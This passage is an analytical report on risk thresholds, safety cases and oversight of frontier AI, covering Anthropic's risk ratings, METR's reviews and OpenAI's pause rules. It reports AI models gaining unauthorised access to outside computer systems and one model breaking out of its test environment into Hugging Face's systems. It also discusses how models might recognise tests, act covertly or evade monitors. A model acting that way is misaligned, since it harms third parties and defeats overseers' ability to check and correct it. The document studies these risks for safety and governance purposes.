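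Russell has continued to press for formal limits in 2026. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. This would avoid using a limit designed for extinction to regulate a cyberattack, or the reverse.

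### What economic models allow

Economists have tried to derive a limit on acceptable risk from how people value money and survival. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. If the annual extinction risk is 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and gains 10%, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the cost rises to 12%, so society should stop using AI at once.

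As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time it would be 55 times richer and would have run a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the benefit fades faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after 4.5 years at a total risk of 4% or, if it fades faster still, after 2.4 years at 2%.

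Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so his results are not suitable as thresholds, but they help explain why thoughtful people disagree. Poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept greater risks than rich people. Jones also found that large risks could become acceptable if AI helped people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does.

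The model makes using AI look better than it is, because consumption stays constant forever once society stops using it. In reality, economies can grow without advanced AI, and people could return to it once they had made it safer. This omission matters a great deal when considering future generations. In the model, a longer future raises the gain from growth and the loss from extinction equally, so the two cancel out. But if the growth would come later anyway, a delay loses only a few years of it, while extinction loses everything. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* similarly complained that Jones had ignored the main arguments against risking extinction.

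Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP each year on reducing the risk was justified, even without counting the benefit to future generations.

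The same prices give a rough idea of what a delay to AI would be worth. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, or about $3,400 per person at today's income. A delay that cost as much would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's chance of dying by 0.034 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000. By this measure, if the risk is several per cent, removing only a small part of it would justify even a delay this costly.

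### Are aircraft the right comparison?

AI developers cannot simply copy the airliner target of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per flight hour, though many people find it natural to ask that AI be at least as safe as an aircraft. If a developer ran a million copies of a model at once, the copies would complete a billion hours of work in about six weeks, so one catastrophe per billion hours would mean almost nine a year. An AI catastrophe could also kill far more people than an airliner crash, which kills at most a few hundred.

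Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with aircraft is misleading. An aircraft is complicated, but engineers understand its parts and mostly have to prevent accidental failures. An AI system may have a simple overall structure, but it is built around a model that nobody understands well. The danger also comes from adversaries, such as criminals who misuse the model, spies who steal it, or the model itself if it is scheming. These researchers see a closer parallel in how organisations protect themselves from disloyal employees. Industries that face intelligent adversaries do not usually have to prove that the risk is below a fixed level.

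Others reply that the comparison with aircraft is useful because it shows where AI falls short. They argue that if developers cannot give the assurance people expect from an aircraft, they should do the research that would make it possible, and people should be alarmed in the meantime. Requiring companies to show that risks are low would also give them a reason to pay for that research. Some on both sides think developers could make a case that the risk is between 1% and 5%, even for powerful models they do not understand. Those who think so might accept such a case in an emergency, such as an imminent war, while still finding the risk horrifying.

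The critics are right that aviation's methods may not work against an adversary, but this doesn't justify accepting more risk. A danger that is harder to measure normally warrants a larger safety margin. The comparison with aviation is a better guide to how much protection the public expects than to how a developer could demonstrate that protection.

Aviation limits also change when regulators think the benefits justify it. In *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, Head (2026) reported in October that, as space launches became more frequent, the Federal Aviation Administration had dropped a rolling limit meant to protect aircraft.

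### The case against a fixed figure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is the fullest discussion of numerical limits for frontier AI. It found that other industries have no agreed limit that AI could adopt. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in one survey ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, becomes 100 times lower when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended to the death of everyone on Earth, it would be less than 1 in 10²² per year, which nobody could demonstrate.

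The main objection to a fixed limit is that nobody can reliably tell whether a model meets it. Koessler and her co-authors accept this and recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out which abilities could push a model above that level and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Day to day, it would base decisions mainly on whether the model had those abilities, since tests can measure abilities more reliably than risk. For example, it might decide that a model able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release.

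This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it means that a company can exceed its own limit and still release the model. To give the limit more force, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeded it might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to block the release, or pay for further tests by outsiders.

A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk. Regulators could check the calculations or require independent assessors. They could also split the estimate between experts, with one estimating how likely terrorists are to obtain a pathogen and another how likely they are to release it. Without a limit, a company can estimate the risk honestly and then decide that it is acceptable after all. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder to do unnoticed.

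Writing safety cases to meet a limit might also get researchers used to arguing that a model is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* includes this objection to safety cases, and the Nimrod review criticised them for the same reason. Having a separate team argue that the model is dangerous might help, and it would not require giving up the limit.

Another objection is that a single figure cannot suit every situation. The benefits of AI and the drawbacks of delay vary, and people disagree about which harms matter most. Franzen, for example, worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other, and a limit on extinction risk would not cover that. Koessler and her co-authors answer that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them. They think regulators have more legitimacy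 to make them, because the public would bear much of the harm. Regulators could set different limits for different harms and revise them openly, as aviation regulators do.

Competition makes it harder to decide which risks a company should count. If a careful company holds back a model and a reckless one releases something similar, the public may face the same risk or a greater one. A company might therefore want to count only the risk it adds beyond what its rivals would create anyway. Koessler et al. warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Greenblatt avoids this by counting all the risk a company creates, even if another company's AI would have caused the same disaster. He compares the companies to three people who shoot someone at the same moment and are each guilty of murder.

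Counting the risk that way assigns responsibility fairly, but it does not remove the pressure on companies to keep up with each other. Russell testified that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described a race that the companies "couldn't pull out of". An industry-wide limit would reduce that pressure, but no company can impose one on its rivals, and a government can enforce one only on the developers within its reach.

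## How developers and reviewers have stated their confidence, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest record of how a frontier developer judges its own catastrophic risks. Researchers argue over limits such as 0.25% or 1 in 100 million, but the company rates its risks in words, mainly "low" and "very low". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed many of these assessments, several with access to unpublished evidence. Its reviewers have generally agreed with the ratings but have often thought the supporting arguments too weak.

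### Anthropic's ratings

The series began in October 2025 with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible".

For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) considered the model's abilities, its apparent goals and the company's chances of catching it. Anthropic found strong reassurance about harms that would take long, reliable work without anyone noticing, but less about harms that a single action could cause. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

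Anthropic published its first full assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026. The report centres on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and rates four dangers.

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it, which makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously fast | Very low |
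| Individuals or small groups use a model to get known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use a model to create new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic considered both the risk its models add to the existing risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Koessler and colleagues had warned that a company that counts only its added risk can excuse almost anything by pointing to its rivals. Reporting both risks makes that excuse harder to use.

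Anthropic also said that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things. But such a test depends on the likelihood of a catastrophe, the harm it would do and the size of the benefits, and the summary of findings has no figure for any of these. The benefits also depend on Anthropic being a better company to have at the frontier than its rivals. Greenblatt expected the leaders of every company to believe this about their own company.

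Anthropic's August 2026 assessment covers its models as of 15 July, including one it used only internally. It raised the rating for risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and changed the rating because it was generally more uncertain.

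The rating for automated research also rose from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement.

Anthropic was right to let greater uncertainty raise its misalignment rating. Bishop and colleagues showed that doubt about a safety argument adds to the overall risk even if the argument's risk estimate stays the same. However, someone who sees only the rating "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic found its models more dangerous or trusted its own reasoning less. More testing might resolve doubts about the reasoning, but a more dangerous model calls for better safeguards or a different model.

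### What "very low" means

People have known for decades that words for probability mean different things to different readers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind, Sherman Kent of the CIA said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

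Kent responded by giving common phrases numerical ranges, which he described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). "Almost certainly not", for example, meant about 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, similarly uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for those up to 1%.

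Anthropic attached no probability to any of the four ratings in its February summary, and its August argument about misalignment also uses words rather than numbers. The closest it came to a number was in describing the size of the harm. It said it was most concerned about sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of another catastrophe, for instance by 50% or more of its previous level. A 50% increase would add five percentage points to a likelihood of 10%, but only 0.05 points to a likelihood of 0.1%. The example doesn't give the starting likelihood or the chance that the sabotage happens.

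The established scales cannot supply the missing number, because they were designed for events such as wars and heatwaves. The IPCC would call a catastrophe with a 10% chance "very unlikely", but hardly anyone would call that risk very low. Even "exceptionally unlikely" allows a risk four times Greenblatt's limit and a million times Russell's. Anthropic's words also describe risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they may not correspond to any single probability.

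A company might reasonably avoid exact figures. The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case preferred words because their probabilities would have been highly subjective, and Graydon and Holloway warned that readers trust precise-looking numbers too much. But a company could give a wide range, such as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so that readers would know what they were disagreeing with. In a study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's phrases for probability to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase reduced the misunderstanding.

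The IPCC also states its confidence separately, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Anthropic's February risk rating for new weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty, comes closest to this approach. If the company had rated misalignment the same way in August, it could have kept its risk rating at "very low" and lowered its stated confidence.

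### The form of the August argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a much clearer structure than the ratings suggest. Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. It then separately considered possible harm through other routes and harm from misalignment that someone had deliberately built into a model.

For the eight listed routes, it divided misalignment into types. Some misalignment is already known. Of the kinds nobody has found, pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour almost everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations. The risk from each type is a product of three factors:

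risk = likelihood of the misalignment × harm if nothing stops it × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic rated most of the factors in words.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nothing stops it | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (already observed) | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for likelihood and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

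Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes misbehave, but argues that the known misbehaviour does little harm. Unknown pervasive misalignment could do enormous harm, and the company says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent that harm. Nearly all the reassurance about this risk must therefore come from evidence that such misalignment is unlikely.

Verbal estimates are harder to multiply than numerical ones. Suppose that "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means safeguards would stop 60% of the harm, and that unmitigated pervasive misalignment would certainly end in catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the risk is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If it means 0.1%, the risk is 0.04%. Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%, which he intended for more powerful AI, falls between the two. The 60%, 1% and 0.1% are invented, but Anthropic's wording is consistent with either result.

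The argument also depends on the list of eight routes being nearly complete. Anthropic supports this largely by saying that its staff thought hard about other routes and found none that worried them more. Aviation regulators rely on a similar list of possible failures, but they can check theirs against decades of accidents.

More depends on Claim 1, which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The company means an ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to judge and control its models. For several later claims, staff looked for serious misalignment, did not find it, and concluded that it was probably absent. That inference holds only if a misaligned model would have shown signs that staff could detect.

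A likelihood ratio shows how strongly doubt about Claim 1 limits the rest. Suppose that a well-behaved model always produces a clean record, and that monitoring would expose 99% of badly misaligned models that could not hide. A clean record would then be 100 times more probable from a well-behaved model than from a misaligned one. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide successfully. The chance of a clean record from a misaligned model becomes:

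0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

The likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 17. Even perfect monitoring of models that cannot hide would raise it only to 20, because the 5% would remain. The chance of a frame-up limited the value of the palm print in Tribe's example in the same way. Anthropic would therefore gain more by testing Claim 1 than by collecting more clean records whose value depends on it.

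The company lists this weakness among the limitations of its argument. It says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Stating these doubts is much better than leaving a reviewer to discover them. But the company doesn't rate each limitation separately, so readers cannot tell how much each one contributed to the move from "very low" to "low".

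Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three days later, the company clarified that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Small changes like this in how a developer describes its evidence can matter, because a monitoring system can miss things even when one of its components works well.

The company also gave a copy of Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of a conflict of interest, since Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. The model might catch honest mistakes that a busy employee would miss, but its approval is poor evidence for Claim 1 because a model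 able to act covertly could also approve the draft.

### Tests that models recognise

Newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves. But if it makes the model behave better, reviewers learn less from tests that find no problems about how the model would behave in deployment.

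Suppose a safe model always passes a test. A dangerous model also always passes if it recognises the test, but otherwise fails 80% of the time.

| Chance that the dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 92% | 1.1 |

If the model has a 90% chance of recognising a test, a pass is almost no evidence that it is safe. Running many similar tests may not help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. If there is a 50% chance that it recognises the whole set, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety cannot exceed 2, however many tests it passes. A failure is still informative, because a safe model would pass whether or not it recognised the test.

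METR raised this problem in its March 2026 review of a separate sabotage assessment that Anthropic had written for Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal bad aims or behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of these tests and investigations. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more.

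The reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. They said they were more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Ordinary use is valuable evidence because a model is less likely to behave as if it is being tested, and because it encounters far more situations than testers could invent.

However, six weeks without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, it would on its own rule out only rates above about 26 a year at 95% confidence. METR could reasonably be more confident than this, because a model capable of catastrophe would probably have caused some smaller incidents or shown surprising new abilities first. But this reasoning fails for a danger that arrives without such warning signs.

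It also requires someone to notice the warning signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

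Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records. It discovered the fourth only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, because its earlier search had missed some tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in testing, so METR's March statement about public use was still accurate. But nobody writing or reviewing the assessments that spring knew about the incident.

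The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious or worse. This search was far stronger than the original, but its result still depends partly on one Claude model's ability and willingness to recognise what another Claude model did, which is another reason Claim 1 matters so much.

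### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the proof

METR stated its confidence most clearly in May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed that the February rating was correct and that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it thought the evidence Anthropic had presented was "inadequate to establish this".

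Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It reasoned that a model that could not do that was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields. The model scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR pointed out that such answers are compatible with any probability between 0% and 50%, so they can hardly show that the probability is very low.

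Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the employees whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up with only one side can bias the result.

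Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In total, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR treated the error as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to "ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that would bring stricter requirements, and according to its introduction, the answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

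METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, however neutral the wording. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that does not mean people have become better at judging how much the tools help.

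Some of the problems would have remained even with a perfect survey. A model might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also gone from a claim about one job to a claim about every kind of dangerous research without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated before other fields, though METR thought this likely.

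METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Without this evidence, the reviewers would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. They recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an extra option closer to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". This is the closest anyone has come to giving Anthropic's phrase a number, though the 1% would be the chance of a model gaining an ability, not the chance of a catastrophe.

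In its review, METR also gave each major claim separate grades for whether Anthropic had presented the information clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. For the overall conclusion, METR graded the presentation "sufficient", found "significant issue(s)" with the reasoning, and marked "agree". A regulator who looked only at whether METR agreed would approve the safety case, but one who required the developer to prove its claim would send it back because of the issues with the reasoning.

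Anthropic could veto the review's publication, although it removed nothing. A veto can make favourable reviews less informative, because readers might never see the unfavourable ones. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic also kept a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter review for METR based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August assessment.

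### How much readers could see in November

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave it unpublished test scores, internal measurements of how training was going and interviews with staff, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR controlled the conclusions and could tell readers when a removal mattered.

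In the public version of its August assessment, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but below a factor of two, its threshold for treating the acceleration as an early warning. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

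METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public claim of "less than two". That claim may have been true, but an estimate so close to the threshold gives little confidence that the true figure is below it, and Anthropic published the claim without stating this uncertainty.

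In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the assessment, went further after reading its results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have "already been crossed".

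METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team thought Anthropic was by October improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main public calculation gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

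The calculation was only part of METR's evidence. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on redacted evidence that experts might interpret differently.

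The November assessment is better evidence than the survey of 16 employees, since the reviewers chose their own methods and saw far more. But the public can check less of it, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the redacted evidence. With the survey, METR could explain in detail in May why an answer of "<50%" did not support "very low", and any reader could follow the argument.

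### How OpenAI's assessments compare

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies models by capability. A model may reach "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, and each level requires stronger safeguards. Testers can check a model's capability level more directly than a claim about catastrophe. But the classification does not measure how likely the safeguards are to fail or how much risk remains, which Anthropic's ratings are meant to express.

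Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made the evaluators more confident that their test and monitoring results were not misleading. An automated review of the model's written reasoning also helped them conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review caught many cases of cheating.

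A checklist like this makes the assumptions behind a test result explicit. It also requires specific answers, and giving a false one is riskier for an employee than being vague. Still, METR had to take OpenAI's word for facts it could not check.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study that used one method to assess the risks from AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had withheld information important to the report's conclusions. Using the same evaluator avoids one problem with comparing the companies' own assessments, which is that Anthropic's "low" may not mean the same as another company's.

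### Publishing evidence before auditing claims

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in September that outside reviewers have focused too early on verifying developers' safety claims. The claims are usually too vague to prove or disprove, and no company has published a set that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers also do not yet have settled ways to measure that risk.

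Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would form hypotheses about what might go wrong and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do. Enforceable standards could come later, once people agreed on what companies were doing and whether it worked.

Cotra expects three benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, which is hard when published documents leave out the practical details and competitors cannot easily talk in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate. People could also judge the evaluators, since they cannot tell from a bare verdict of "low risk" whether the investigation was any good.

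METR's reviews support much of this. Readers learned more about Anthropic's evidence from the detail about the survey's lowest answer than from the rating. But METR could find the problem only because Anthropic had made a claim specific enough to criticise, so structured claims can help produce evidence as well as depend on it. Barrett and colleagues' search for defeaters works similarly.

Publishing everything is not possible. METR withheld the prompts and code behind its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, although Cotra thought a careful reader of the report could interpret the findings about as well as an insider. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic's redactions left readers of the November assessment much less able to interpret its findings. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that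 the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

That argument has some force, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down, but it is a weaker reason to keep the evidence from every outsider except METR. A second team could examine the same material under the same confidentiality rules and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's. If the teams disagreed about evidence with several plausible interpretations, the public could learn that without learning any of Anthropic's methods.

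## Who has to prove what about frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings even when it found the arguments for them inadequate. If a regulator had to act on such a review, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. The rule could let a company proceed unless someone shows that its model is dangerous, or make it stop unless it shows that the model is safe. The second rule is much like the advice tutiorists gave about doubtful contracts.

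Who carries the burden of proof matters more as the standard of proof gets stricter. Suppose that side must reach 95% confidence. Whichever side it is, a model goes ahead if reviewers are more than 95% confident that it is safe, and stops if they are less than 5% confident. Between those figures, the outcome depends on who carries the burden. At a standard of 99%, that range runs from 1% to 99%. On the balance of probabilities, the burden matters only when reviewers are exactly 50% confident.

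The two rules also give companies different reasons to investigate. A company that may proceed until someone proves danger has little to gain from looking for it. If the company must prove safety instead, it has to fund the research, although it may be tempted to look mainly for evidence of safety.

### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Developers' policies mix the two defaults. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. This doesn't specify whether the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient or somebody else must show that they are not. The burden of proof is clearer for dangerous abilities, because companies often act if they "cannot rule out" that a model has one.

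In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. These made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked more requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to need these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

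OpenAI reasoned in the same way about cyberattacks in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI acted on a few days of preliminary test results and some expert assessments, without waiting for more evidence.

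OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company to release a model at the "High" level, one below Critical, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, the same condition applies during development. OpenAI therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. The company had tightened its controls over biology in a similar way (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 1 September, it was planning a broad release in which only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber tools, according to Fried (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

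In both cases doubt counted against the developer, but it led to extra safeguards rather than the loss of the model. The developer then decided for itself whether those safeguards were good enough.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also leaves the standard of proof unstated. Suppose two companies each estimate a 10% chance that their model has a dangerous ability. One treats anything below 20% as ruled out and does nothing, while the other uses a 5% threshold and adds safeguards. Both can truthfully say they act on whatever they cannot rule out.

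### The Hugging Face incident

This kind of rule does not help with an ability the company never suspected. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Astra was not involved.

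OpenAI then slowed its training and took on the burden of proof for its largest planned run. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on its latest models intended for release. It kept the largest run on hold while it did smaller experiments to establish "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

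OpenAI did not specify how much more evidence it needed, but it was much more exact about alarms during training. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. The people deciding whether to restart the largest run had no comparable instructions.

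A strict default is easier to accept for alarms because a developer loses far less by pausing one activity than by abandoning a model. The monitoring still takes computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases before training

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reported that OpenAI had just paused training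 of its newest models after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, confines it and monitors it. Another team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent.

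The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, staff must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

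The written dissent gives one person the job of finding defeaters, and it produces a record of what the training team knew. The vetoes make approval harder to get, much as a larger majority makes it harder for a jury to convict. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous run. If they judge independently, the chance that all three pass it is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

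Letting any one of three reviewers block a run also makes it more likely that a safe run will be blocked. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, their mistakes will overlap, so adding reviewers will stop fewer unsafe runs and block fewer safe ones than it would if they were independent.

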